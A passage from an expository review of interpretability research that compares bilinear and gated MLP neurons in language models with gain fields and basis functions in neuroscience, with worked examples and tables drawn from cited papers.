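Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and showed which output it affected. Testing with the trigger separates the groups even better, but an investigator wouldn't normally know the trigger. The tensor method needs a clean earlier copy for comparison, which an investigator may not have, and it doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at tracing them to particular components.

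In a related test, they trained the house-number network on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time. After it had learned 9, they removed that digit from the training data and later put it back. The part of the tensor for the output "9" was similar across the stages without 9, and unrelated to the same part in the stages with it. The method also found distinct phases across 101 saved copies of a two-layer language model, while other measures separated only the earliest copies from the rest. That model had attention layers but no MLP layers, so this result isn't evidence about what a bilinear MLP learns from text.

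Few researchers have worked on analyses of this kind. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a broad survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (August 2026), refers to "a handful of very recent works" that focus on such structure. Thomas Dooms is an author of the eigenvector papers, the tensor similarity paper and both bilinear autoencoder papers discussed below, so the findings still need confirmation from independent groups.

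### The obstacle of SwiGLU

A SwiGLU layer has no fixed interaction matrix, because its switch depends on the input. We can see how much the method would miss by splitting the switch into a constant and a variable part. Since sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), a SwiGLU neuron is

h = ½(w·x)(v·x) + ½ tanh(w·x/2)(w·x)(v·x)

The first term is half a bilinear neuron and has an interaction matrix, but the second term has none. For the neuron in the first table, the two terms are 3 and 2.28 for the input x, which add up to the same 5.28 as before. For −x they are 3 and −2.28, which add up to 0.72.

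The second term is as large as the first when the switch is fully on, and cancels it completely when the switch is fully off. Using only the first term would mean treating every switch as half on. Tuomi's measurements suggest that this would describe trained gates poorly, because they tend to stay below zero until a token turns them on.

Pearce and colleagues changed the model instead of the method by retraining TinyLlama with bilinear layers. The converted model has exact interaction matrices, but they compared only losses, so we don't know whether the matrices are readable or whether the converted layers work the same way as the originals. A layer could learn a new way to produce similar predictions during the further training. A convincing test would have to check that a circuit found in the converted model also exists in the original.

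### Bilinear autoencoders

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and applies a bilinear layer to its activations. An ordinary SAE represents each feature as a direction. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) replaced these linear features with products. Each latent (the autoencoder's counterpart of a hidden neuron) computes (l·x)(r·x), where x is the activation vector and l and r are learned vectors. The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of coordinates of x, instead of x itself.

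For Qwen3-0.6B, the first model studied, x has 1,024 coordinates and the table has more than a million entries. Training does not have to build the table, because the error depends only on the overlaps between latents, and the overlap between two latents is (l₁·l₂)(r₁·r₂). Training an autoencoder with 16,384 latents took about ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card and used about 8 million tokens.

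Products are useful because a weighted sum of latents is another quadratic form, whose shape can be read from its eigenvalues. For example, x₁² + x₂² is constant on a circle, so one latent that combines two squares can represent a circular arrangement of concepts. An ordinary SAE would have to cover the circle with several directions. A drawback is that the autoencoder can't distinguish an activation from its opposite, because xxᵀ is the same for x and −x.

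Dooms and Gauderis also encouraged each latent to be active on few tokens. They measured this with a score that is 0 if a latent responds to a single token and 1 if it responds equally to all of them. They could lower the average score from 0.6 to 0.2 without harming the reconstruction. About 2% of latents still stayed active on many tokens.

To look for curved structure, they grouped latents that worked together in reconstruction, took the three most important eigenvectors of each group, and plotted the model's activations along them. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle in one plot, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle in another. They examined about 50 groups and published the most interesting ones. Roughly half had some structure beyond straight lines, although most concepts seemed to be linear.

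Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, repeated the idea on a newer model, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of latent:

| Latent | What it computes | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One square, (w·x)² | Worst |
| Composite | A weighted sum of a few squares | Middle |
| Quadratic | A weighted sum of any number of squares | Best |

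The order was the same in every layer they tested. Most composite latents needed no more than five dimensions, and some had recognisable meanings. One responded to references to the United States, with a separate cluster for each token of "U.S.". Another gave "in" opposite signs before a time and before a place. But unrestricted quadratic latents mostly used all the available dimensions, and Dooms and colleagues conclude that the simple structure doesn't emerge unless the design requires it. By contrast, Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors approximated most output features in the bilinear language models without this requirement. Their result describes how a layer computes an output, whereas Dooms and colleagues studied how best to compress the activations that pass through a model.

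That difference also limits what we can learn about SwiGLU from the autoencoders. Both Qwen models were trained without bilinear MLP layers, so the method can be applied to the kind of model people use. But the interaction matrices are part of the autoencoder, and they describe patterns in the residual stream, not how an MLP layer computed them. Neither paper tests whether the language model uses these patterns, and both list interventions to test this as future work.

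The autoencoders allow an exact comparison between training runs. In the 2025 experiments, Dooms and Gauderis found that two basic autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point were more than 99% similar as whole functions. The 2026 experiments compared autoencoders with different penalties on activity. At similar levels of sparsity, the spaces covered by all their latents agreed by more than 90%, but individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%. The set of quadratic patterns is therefore much more reproducible than any one latent, so a label for one latent may not apply to another autoencoder trained on the same model.

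## Do trained networks use multiplication as gain fields do?

The interaction matrices of a bilinear layer show which products it computes, but a network that computes products does not necessarily have gain fields. Gain fields can also develop in networks that have no multiplying units.

### Gain fields from units that only add

Zipser and Andersen trained a small network to work out where a stimulus is relative to the head. As Andersen and Zipser describe it, the input is 100 retinal units, with bell-shaped receptive fields 8° apart, and four eye-position units, whose activity rises as the eyes turn right, left, up or down. The activity of the output units rises or falls steadily with the horizontal or vertical position of the stimulus relative to the head. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a threshold term, then passes the total through a sigmoid, and no unit in the network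 multiplies two signals.

Zipser and Andersen trained the network with backpropagation, which calculates how the output error depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Within about 1,000 trials the error fell below 8°. After training, the hidden units had gain fields, which were generally planar, like most of those in area 7a. Zipser later wrote that the hidden units could account in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area. The network did not produce the peaked gain fields that they had found in 22% of recorded cells, and they suggested that those cells may not take part in this transformation.

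As in Navarro, Smithson and Stringer's model, the sigmoid can make addition look like multiplication, depending on where the unit is on the curve. Suppose a stimulus adds 1 to a hidden unit's total input, and turning the eyes from left to right also adds 1. The table shows how much the stimulus increases the unit's activity, as a percentage of the unit's maximum.

| Total with eyes left and no stimulus | Extra activity, eyes left | Extra activity, eyes right |
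|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| −1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.1% |

In the top row, turning the eyes nearly triples the response to the stimulus. In the middle row, it raises the unit's background activity but leaves the response to the stimulus unchanged. In the bottom row, it shrinks the response because the unit is close to its maximum. All three units perform the same operation and differ only in their thresholds.

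Andersen and Zipser used this to explain a puzzling feature of their recordings. In 28% of the neurons with planar gain fields, background firing and the visual response changed together, while in 48% only the visual response changed. The network tended to produce the first pattern when training could adjust the thresholds, and often produced the second when they fixed the thresholds in advance.

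The network also developed gain fields that its task did not require. Its target was retinal position plus eye position. A weighted sum of the retinal units can approximate retinal position, and the eye-position units already supply eye position, so the output units could have computed the target without a hidden layer. Zipser acknowledged that the network was more elaborate than the task needed. When he and Andersen replaced the target with a bell-shaped head-centred receptive field, which does require the two signals to interact, the hidden units' overall activity was again planar. A gain field is therefore weak evidence that a network needs two signals to interact, and also weak evidence that its units multiply.

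These results don't depend on backpropagation, which few people think is how the brain learns. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a network on the same problem by reinforcement learning, and it behaved much like the backpropagation networks and the neurons of area 7a.

Gain fields also emerged in a network trained for a different task, predicting how an arm moves. A Bayes filter tracks a changing quantity, such as the arm's position, by predicting its next value and then correcting the prediction with sensory evidence. Sokoloski (2015), in *Implementing a Bayes Filter in a Neural Circuit*, built a circuit that makes the correction with weighted sums of neural responses. He trained a multilayer perceptron to make the predictions, without building in any knowledge of how the arm moves. For a simulated arm that swings like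 a pendulum, the perceptron's hidden layer used gain fields to represent position and velocity. The arm's next position is roughly its current position plus its velocity times the elapsed time, so the network again had to add two quantities that populations of neurons represent.

Recording a neuron's responses isn't enough to show that a language model relies on multiplication, because an ordinary MLP neuron, with one weighted sum and a smooth rectifier, could have a gain field. We also need to know what the model's units compute and what later layers do with the results.

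### Networks that learn to add angles

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Each number corresponds to an angle, so a network that learns modular addition has to add angles. By trigonometric identities, it can do this with products of sines and cosines. The networks are small enough for researchers to analyze completely.

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) studied a network in which each hidden neuron adds a weight u for the first number to a weight v for the second and squares the sum. Squaring builds multiplication into the network, because (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². Each neuron is a bilinear neuron with two identical weight vectors.

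Gromov worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. Each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave around the clock face. If the two numbers correspond to angles A and B, the neuron computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½(cos 2A + cos 2B) + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

For angles of 30° and 20°, the four parts on the right are 1, 0.633, 0.643 and 0.985, for a total of 3.261. Only the 0.643, which is cos 50°, is useful for addition, and the neuron's activity doesn't reveal it separately.

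The readout extracts it by combining many neurons. Each neuron's waves start at different points, or phases: φ₁ for the first number, φ₂ for the second and φ₃ for the output weights. Gromov chose φ₁ and φ₂ at random and set φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. This makes every neuron's cos(A + B) term peak at the correct answer. The other terms have phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they mostly cancel, and they cancel more completely with more neurons.

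Training finds almost the same solution. Gromov reports that the trained weights are periodic and that their phases approximately obey the same rule. Training also adjusts the phases to cancel the unwanted terms better than random phases do. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates, helps explain why. It concerns networks of this type with at least 4(P − 1) hidden neurons, where P is the number of positions on the clock face. If such a network separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible margin, each neuron must use cosine waves of a single frequency and obey the phase rule.

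Like a basis set, the hand-built network's hidden layer can support different functions with different output weights. Every hidden neuron also contains cos(A − B), so output weights with φ₃ = φ₁ − φ₂ would make those terms peak together, and the network would subtract. Gromov similarly notes that functions that relabel the sum, such as doubling it modulo 97, need only new output weights. Subtraction might be less accurate in a trained network, because training fits the phases to addition.

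### Products from rectifiers

In a network with ReLU neurons, nothing squares or multiplies the hidden neuron's input, but a rectifier can supply an approximate square. Any number z satisfies

max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|

The V-shaped graph of |z| resembles a parabola, so rectifying cos A + cos B produces a cos A × cos B term, along with others. Gromov found that his weights also work with ReLU, although the network needs more neurons to reach 100% accuracy.

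ReLU networks may work best with somewhat different weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructed networks for addition modulo 97, using 40 random seeds and different numbers of neurons. Square-wave input weights, which jump between two values, gave the best accuracy with ReLU, while cosine weights were best for neurons that square their input. The functions that hidden neurons learn can therefore depend on the layer's nonlinearity as well as the task.

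Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Its MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. They found that the model represents each number by its sine and cosine at five main frequencies. They then looked at the weighted sums of hidden neurons that determine the model's answer. At one frequency, the largest terms in such a sum were

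44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B

The two coefficients are almost equal and opposite, as the formula for cos(A + B) requires. The model has ten such sums, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. In each sum, a single cosine or sine of A + B explained at least 93% of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues also found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. When they replaced the activity of these neurons with the polynomials, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

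This fit is less informative than it looks, because a neuron that only adds its inputs and rectifies the sum would pass the same test. For an idealised neuron max(0, cos A + cos B), with all angles equally common, a second-degree polynomial explains about 99% of the variance. The plain cosines, ½(cos A + cos B), account for 74% of the variance, and the product, cos A × cos B, for only 22%.

Nanda and colleagues ran a stricter and more convincing test. They kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that vary as the cosine or sine of A + B, and removed everything else, including the plain cosines. The loss fell by 77%. The model therefore gets its answers from the approximate products, and the rest of the neurons' activity slightly interferes.

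The attention heads may share the multiplying with the rectifiers. An attention head multiplies information from other tokens by weights that also depend on the input, so it computes true products. Two of this model's four heads approximately compute second-degree polynomials of the same kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still describes the algorithm that such networks learn as one that uses trigonometric identities.

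### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this method in models trained on ordinary text. They tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have ungated MLP layers, and Llama 3.1-8B, which has gated ones, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number partly as a point on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and partly as a position along a line. The circle with period 10, for example, represents the last digit. A circle combined with a line gives a helix, so they call the whole representation a generalised helix.

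Copying GPT-J's internal representation of the first number in one sum into a run on a different sum tests whether the model uses the helix. The effect is measured by how much the copying raises the score of the first sum's answer. At the most effective layer, copying the full vector raised the score by 8.34. Copying only the part that the helix describes raised it by 7.21, and copying a polynomial fit instead raised it by 3.09.

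Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the final token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. The model still solved 80% of the problems when only 1% of the MLP neurons were active as normal and the rest were fixed at their average values.

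Products should appear where the model combines the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use the trigonometric identities at this step, but they couldn't isolate the computation. We don't know whether GPT-J's MLP layers approximate the products, as the ReLU network's do, but they couldn't compute them exactly. Some small networks add angles by another method, which Zhong and colleagues named "Pizza". Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

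Llama is the only one of the three models whose MLP neurons multiply, and the evidence that it uses this method is weaker. Its helix for the sum affected its answers less than the other two models' helices affected theirs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the gated layers are responsible but did not test this. They did their detailed analysis on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to interpret, so we don't know what Llama's gates contribute to addition.

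### The directions a gated neuron reads and writes

Researchers can also look for gain fields in the weights of gated neurons. As before, w and v are the weight vectors of the gate and the other factor, and u is the output vector.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosines between these vectors for every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They sorted the neurons into six classes by whether the output direction matches either of the directions the neuron reads. A cosine counts as a match if its absolute value is at least 0.5, meaning the lines along the two vectors are at most 60° apart.

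Only the cosine between v and u has a meaningful sign. Reversing both vectors leaves the neuron's effect unchanged but flips the sign of the cosine between w and u, so that sign has no meaning of its own. The last column gives each row's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

| Class | v and u | w and u | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Match | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | No match | 34.7% |
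| Depletion | Opposite directions | Match | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite directions | No match | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | No match | Match | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | No match | No match | 54.6% |

Chance is not a good explanation for these cosines, since two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even among the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze classed as having orthogonal outputs, many belonged to clusters whose cosines between v and u were clearly above or below zero.

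The proportions vary between models and with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write in a direction that matches one they read, and more than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the share of neurons with a match reaches 50%. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. Towards the end of the network, neurons more often write the opposite of what they read, and most of the few matches are proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers.

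Conditional enrichment looks most like a gain field. In the ideal case, u is the same as v, with a length of 1, and w is perpendicular to both. Ignoring normalisation and the other neurons, the stream's component along v then changes from v·x to

(1 + Swish(w·x))(v·x)

The gate signal scales whatever is already present in direction v. When w·x is 2, the component becomes 2.76 times as large, and when w·x is 0 it doesn't change. Gerstner and Schütze give a hypothetical example in which v and u represent the word "review" and w represents the expectation of a verb. When a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing prediction for or against "review".

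Neurons in trained networks rarely come close to this ideal, because the cosine between v and u is usually well below 1. At a cosine of 0.6, 64% of the output vector's squared length is perpendicular to v. Such a neuron mainly adds related information and only partly amplifies what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze's example is a neuron that responds to "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

### Double checking

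Gerstner and Schütze examined individual neurons and found that w and v often represent the same concept, which they call double checking. The cosine between w and v is close to zero for most neurons, but this doesn't show that the two factors carry different signals, as retinal position and eye position do.

This is possible because two perpendicular directions can both be close to a third. If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), their cosine is zero, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a word, the neuron tests for that word along both w and v.

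A second test makes the detector more selective. If we ignore the small negative values of Swish, the neuron responds positively to half of all possible directions of x when w and v are the same, but to only a quarter when they are perpendicular. A plain bilinear neuron, which lacks Swish, would also respond strongly when both weighted sums were negative.

In a gain field, the two factors are separate pieces of information. Knowing where a monkey's eyes are pointing doesn't tell you where on its retina a light will appear. In double checking, each factor is partial evidence about the same thing, and the product combines the evidence. A neuron can have perpendicular w and v in either case, so you can't tell the two apart from the weights alone.

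Gerstner and Schütze's main case studies, all in OLMo-7B, include three examples of double checking:

| What the neuron promotes | What both factors indicate | Cosine of w and v |
|---|---|---|
| "well", as in "Oh, well" | "well" is already a likely next word | 0.48 |
| "these", as in "these days" | "today" or "nowadays" is likely and "these" is not | 0.50 |
| "there", as in "here or there" | Words such as "here" or "therein" are likely | −0.03 |

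Only the "there" neuron has nearly perpendicular reading vectors. In each of the other two neurons, the vectors are about 60° apart, so it is less surprising that both detect the same thing. A bilinear neuron with weight vectors of length 1 and the same cosine between them as in the first neuron would have eigenvalues of 0.74 and −0.26, so its positive square would outweigh its negative one. It would fall between a detector for a single direction and a product of two independent signals.

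A shorter survey of other OLMo neurons found more examples. One conditional enrichment neuron in layer 4 is active on "Italy", and its w and v are both close to "Italy" and "Rome" once the sign of v is reversed. Another is active on "Egypt", and all three of its vectors are related to Egypt. The gate of a conditional neuron should by definition supply a separate condition, but Gerstner and Schütze conclude that conditional neurons often behave much like unconditional ones. If so, far fewer neurons than the 34.7% in the table work like gain fields.

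Among the case studies, the clearest candidate for a gain field is a proportional change neuron that promotes "when". Its gate opens if "when" is absent from the stream, and the strength of time-related words then determines how much it promotes "when". If those words are absent too, it suppresses "when" further. The two factors differ, although both concern time. The negation circuit in the small bilinear language model combines less closely related signals, negative sentiment and negation.

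One neuron also reverses the sign of its output, which no biological gain can do. It normally removes the word "again" from the stream, but on the token "once" it strengthens "again", as in "once again". The sign reverses because the gate's weighted sum on "once" is slightly below zero, where Swish is slightly negative. Gerstner and Schütze believe this is the first known case in which negative values of Swish play an important part.

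We can't estimate from these examples how common double checking is. Gerstner and Schütze chose the neurons in their main case studies partly because the output vectors pointed clearly to particular words, and found some of the other neurons because they were strongly active on a particular name. Both methods favour neurons that detect something nameable. The neurons in the main case studies also come from the last few layers, whereas conditional enrichment is most common in earlier layers.

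### What the cosines leave out

Whether a neuron's two factors carry separate signals depends on the text as well as on the cosine between their weight vectors. In the earlier example, w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so the cosine is zero whatever the text. If the stream's first two coordinates vary independently, the neuron multiplies two separate signals. If they are always equal, w·x and v·x are the same number, so both factors carry the same signal.

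The covariance of the two sums, which measures how far they rise and fall together across a body of text, is

wᵀΣv

where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of x. If the coordinates were uncorrelated and varied equally, this would be proportional to w·v, and the cosine would be a reliable guide. Otherwise, perpendicular weight vectors can give strongly correlated signals, and overlapping ones can give uncorrelated signals. Gerstner and Schütze's method uses no text, which lets it classify every neuron in a model in under a minute, but for the same reason it can't measure this.

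The cosines also don't measure how often the gate is open. Tuomi found that a gate's resting level depends on its overlap with the average direction of the stream, which is not one of the neuron's own weight vectors. In Phi-2, an ungated model, the median hidden neuron is active on 7.6% of tokens, compared with 48% before training. Two gated neurons with identical cosines could therefore behave differently. One gate might vary across all kinds of text, as eye position varies across everything a monkey looks at, while the other stays almost shut except on a few words.

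The constant-ratio test for parietal gain fields can't show whether trained networks use multiplication in the same way, because a gated neuron's formula guarantees that each factor scales the effect of the other. The parietal experiment's separate control of the two signals is more useful to copy. Experimenters moved a monkey's eyes while keeping the stimulus at the same place on the retina. With a language model, they could change whether a verb is likely to come next while keeping the evidence for "review" the same, and check whether w·x changes while v·x doesn't. Gerstner and Schütze plan to remove groups of neurons, which would show what those neurons contribute to the model but not whether their two factors carry separate signals.

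## Are the hidden neurons better read as basis functions or as feature detectors?

Gerstner and Schütze chose case studies that favour the feature-detector reading, and acknowledged that their interpretations may not carry over to other neurons. A fairer test requires falsifiable predictions from each reading.

### What each reading predicts

If a neuron is a feature detector, one describable property of the input should explain when it is silent, moderately active, and strongly active. The neuron's effect on the residual stream should also make sense given that property, as when a neuron that responds to "Ireland" writes "Dublin". We can reasonably allow a gated neuron one property for each sign, because positive and negative activity push the stream in opposite directions. A neuron that has many unrelated triggers, or whose effect is unrelated to its trigger, is not a feature detector in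 this sense.

If a neuron is a basis function, several readouts should use it with different weights, and its contribution to a readout should make sense only alongside those of other neurons. It should also be possible to replace the whole set with different neurons without changing what the layer computes. The parietal model has all these properties. For example, moving every receptive-field centre by 6°, half the distance between neighbours, would change the description of every unit, but the readouts would work about as well.

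Having several readouts isn't evidence for basis functions over feature detectors, since later layers could also use a detector for French in many ways. Whether the neurons could be replaced is more informative, because if a set of neurons with quite different labels would compute the same thing, the labels can't explain the layer.

### Different neurons, same function

Four bilinear neurons, each multiplying a cosine or sine of r by a cosine or sine of e, were enough to add two angles. A different set of three neurons can also add them. The table uses the same angles as before, r = 30° and e = 20°.

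| Hidden neuron | Activity | Weight for cos(r + e) | Weight for sin(r + e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (cos r + sin r) cos e | 1.284 | 1 | 1 |
| cos r (sin e − cos e) | −0.518 | 0 | 1 |
| sin r (cos e + sin e) | 0.641 | −1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.643** | **0.766** |

The sums are cos 50° and sin 50°, as they were with four neurons. To see why, multiply out the readout for the cosine:

(cos r cos e + sin r cos e) − (sin r cos e + sin r sin e) = cos r cos e − sin r sin e

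The unwanted term, sin r cos e, is in both brackets and cancels. In the readout for the sine, cos r cos e cancels in the same way. (Programmers use this trick to multiply complex numbers with three multiplications instead of four.)

The two sets of neurons produce identical outputs for every input, so you can't tell from a layer's inputs and outputs which set it contains. The neurons would still get different labels. The neuron in the top row has a receptive field centred at 45°, because cos r + sin r = √2 cos(r − 45°), while the receptive fields in the four-neuron set are centred at 0° and 90°.

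Infinitely many other sets of products can produce the same sums. For any two angles φ and ψ, we can replace r by r − φ and e by e − ψ in all four original products, then adjust the output weights to compensate. By choosing φ, we can centre a receptive field anywhere.

The three-neuron set can't fully replace the original four products, however, because no weighted sum of the three gives cos(r − e), which the four could also produce. Whether one set can replace another therefore depends on which readouts the later layers use. A network trained only to add angles could end up with the smaller set, whose neurons would be less flexible than a true basis.

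### Eigenvectors can be arbitrary too

Since the interaction matrix for a readout is the same for both sets of neurons, its eigenvectors might seem to offer a neutral description. For cos(r + e), the matrix is:

| | cos r | sin r | cos e | sin e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cos r** | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| **sin r** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| **cos e** | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sin e** | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues, ½, ½, −½ and −½, come in equal pairs, which leaves the eigenvectors undetermined. For any angle θ, the vector

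p = (cos θ, sin θ, cos θ, −sin θ)/√2

is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Its overlap with the input is

p·x = [cos(r − θ) + cos(e + θ)]/√2

which is largest when r = θ and e = −θ. If a computer happened to return the eigenvector with θ = 0°, we might label it "stimulus at the point of gaze, eyes straight ahead". With θ = 20°, the label would be "stimulus 20° right of gaze, eyes 20° left". Both stimuli are directly in front of the head. The matrix has an eigenvector for every such combination, and nothing in the algebra favours one over another.

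This freedom comes from the function itself. Raising r by 10° and lowering e by 10° leaves r + e unchanged, so no analysis of cos(r + e) alone can single out one combination. Exact ties between eigenvalues are unlikely in a trained layer, but near-ties cause a similar problem because a small change in the weights can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. The negation circuit doesn't have this problem because its two main eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are far apart.

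The eigenvalues also show that two neurons can't add angles. If two neurons could produce the cosine and sine of r + e, each neuron would be a weighted sum of those two readouts. Any such sum (unless both weights are zero) has four non-zero eigenvalues, but a bilinear neuron has at most two.

### Why the hidden neurons could still be special

These examples show that some sets of neurons are replaceable, but not that we can mix a layer's neurons however we like. A gated layer multiplies each neuron's w·x by the same neuron's v·x, so mixing the neurons before this step changes the result.

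Suppose one neuron multiplies 2 by 3 and another multiplies 1 by −1, giving 6 and −1. A 45° rotation replaces each pair of factors, first 2 and 1, then 3 and −1, with their sum and difference divided by √2. The new products are (3 × 2)/2 = 3 and (1 × 4)/2 = 2. The total is still 5, so a later layer that uses only the total is unaffected. But the new products also include cross terms, such as 2 × −1, and no fixed weighted sum of them can recover the original two products for every input. The rotation therefore changes the computation if later layers use the two neurons differently.

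The angle example also has unusually few constraints. Each of its two readouts is determined by ten numbers, which gives 20 constraints. Each of the three neurons has ten weights, but two degrees of freedom only rescale its vectors against one another, which leaves 24 adjustable numbers to satisfy those constraints. A bilinear layer of the size Shazeer trained has 768 outputs, each with 295,296 possible products, so it has 227 million constraints and only 4.7 million weights. We shouldn't expect continuous families of equivalent sets of neurons in such a layer, unless part of it has a special symmetry as angle addition does. This count applies only to sets whose outputs match on every possible input. Sets whose outputs nearly match on ordinary text could be much more common.

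Researchers call coordinates like these a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B, which has SwiGLU layers. They looked for the smallest group of coordinates that let the model match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". The group was about 100 times smaller when they used the hidden neurons than when they used the MLP layer's output coordinates, which come after the down-projection has mixed the neurons together.

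This is good evidence that the hidden neurons are the right coordinates to inspect, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a nameable meaning. The angle-adding neurons are also the coordinates in which their layer multiplies, and they don't each have a nameable meaning.

### Explaining construction instead of listing features

Sharkey suggested studying how a layer constructs its output features from simpler ingredients, which avoids the question of what each neuron means. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If the number of features grows exponentially with the number of neurons, nobody will be able to list them all. Sharkey's approach would not need that list, much as we can understand a program by reading its code without listing everything it might do.

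Sharkey argued that this approach is hard to apply to ordinary MLP layers. A ReLU neuron's output is m × (w·x), where m is 1 if the rectifier passes the signal and 0 if it blocks it. Explaining the output requires explaining m, but the only general way to find m is to compute the neuron's response, which Sharkey considers circular. In a bilinear layer, the corresponding multiplier is a weighted sum of the input features, so each feature contributes to it separately.

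Suppose features A, B and C add 1, 1 and −1 to a neuron's weighted sum. The table compares a ReLU neuron with a bilinear neuron that squares the sum.

| Features present | ReLU neuron | Bilinear neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

If features interact only in pairs, we can predict the last row by adding the three rows for pairs and subtracting the three rows for single features. For the bilinear neuron this gives 4 + 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is correct. For the ReLU neuron it gives 2 + 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, but the correct value is 1. To understand the ReLU neuron, we therefore have to study all three features together, and with more features we have to study larger groups. SwiGLU has the same problem, because its gate is a nonlinear function of the whole weighted sum.

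Sharkey treats one factor as a set of default output features and the other as a modifier of those features. He suggested that researchers look for the default features that each input feature modifies most, and concentrate on pairs of features that occur together in real data. He also described a variant in which training keeps w·x small and each neuron computes (1 + w·x)(v·x). The multiplier 1 + w·x would stay close to 1 and never become negative, so it would resemble a biological gain more closely than the multiplier in an ordinary bilinear neuron does.

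He didn't test these ideas, and he called this part of his note speculative. The negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues later found is a small success for the approach, since it explains an output feature by a pair of input features, with no need to interpret any hidden neuron. But they still needed a sparse autoencoder to list the input features. In a deep network, one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so if there are too many output features to list, there may be too many input features as well.

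### Does one description fit one neuron?

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of the detector reading in a gated model, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They produced two descriptions for each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for positive activity and one for negative. A language model read passages that strongly activated a neuron and proposed up to 25 descriptions. A second model then used each description alone to predict the neuron's activity on other passages, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activity.

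On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The gap was smaller, 0.38 against 0.34, when Choi and colleagues used a predictor not trained for the task. A correlation of 0.61 corresponds to 37% of the variance, so a typical description accounts for some of a neuron's activity but leaves most of it unexplained. The expert did no better despite several attempts per neuron, which suggests that many neurons have no simple description, though the predictor may also have used good descriptions poorly.

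The test is also biased towards detectors, because it used the 20 passages with the strongest activity and only five random ones. The invented parietal neuron from the start of the comparison had its strongest response in the table, 40 spikes per second, to a flash 10° right of gaze with the eyes 20° right. An observer who saw only that response could label the neuron "flash 30° right of the head". But with the eyes straight ahead, a flash at that place is 20° from the neuron's preferred spot and produces a weaker response. A textbook basis function could therefore pass as a detector in a test that relies on the strongest responses.

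*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compared neurons with transcoder features on both strong and weaker responses. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest responses of neurons were about as easy to tell apart by meaning as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range of activity. The paper found that a neuron's weaker responses often form several coherent groups.

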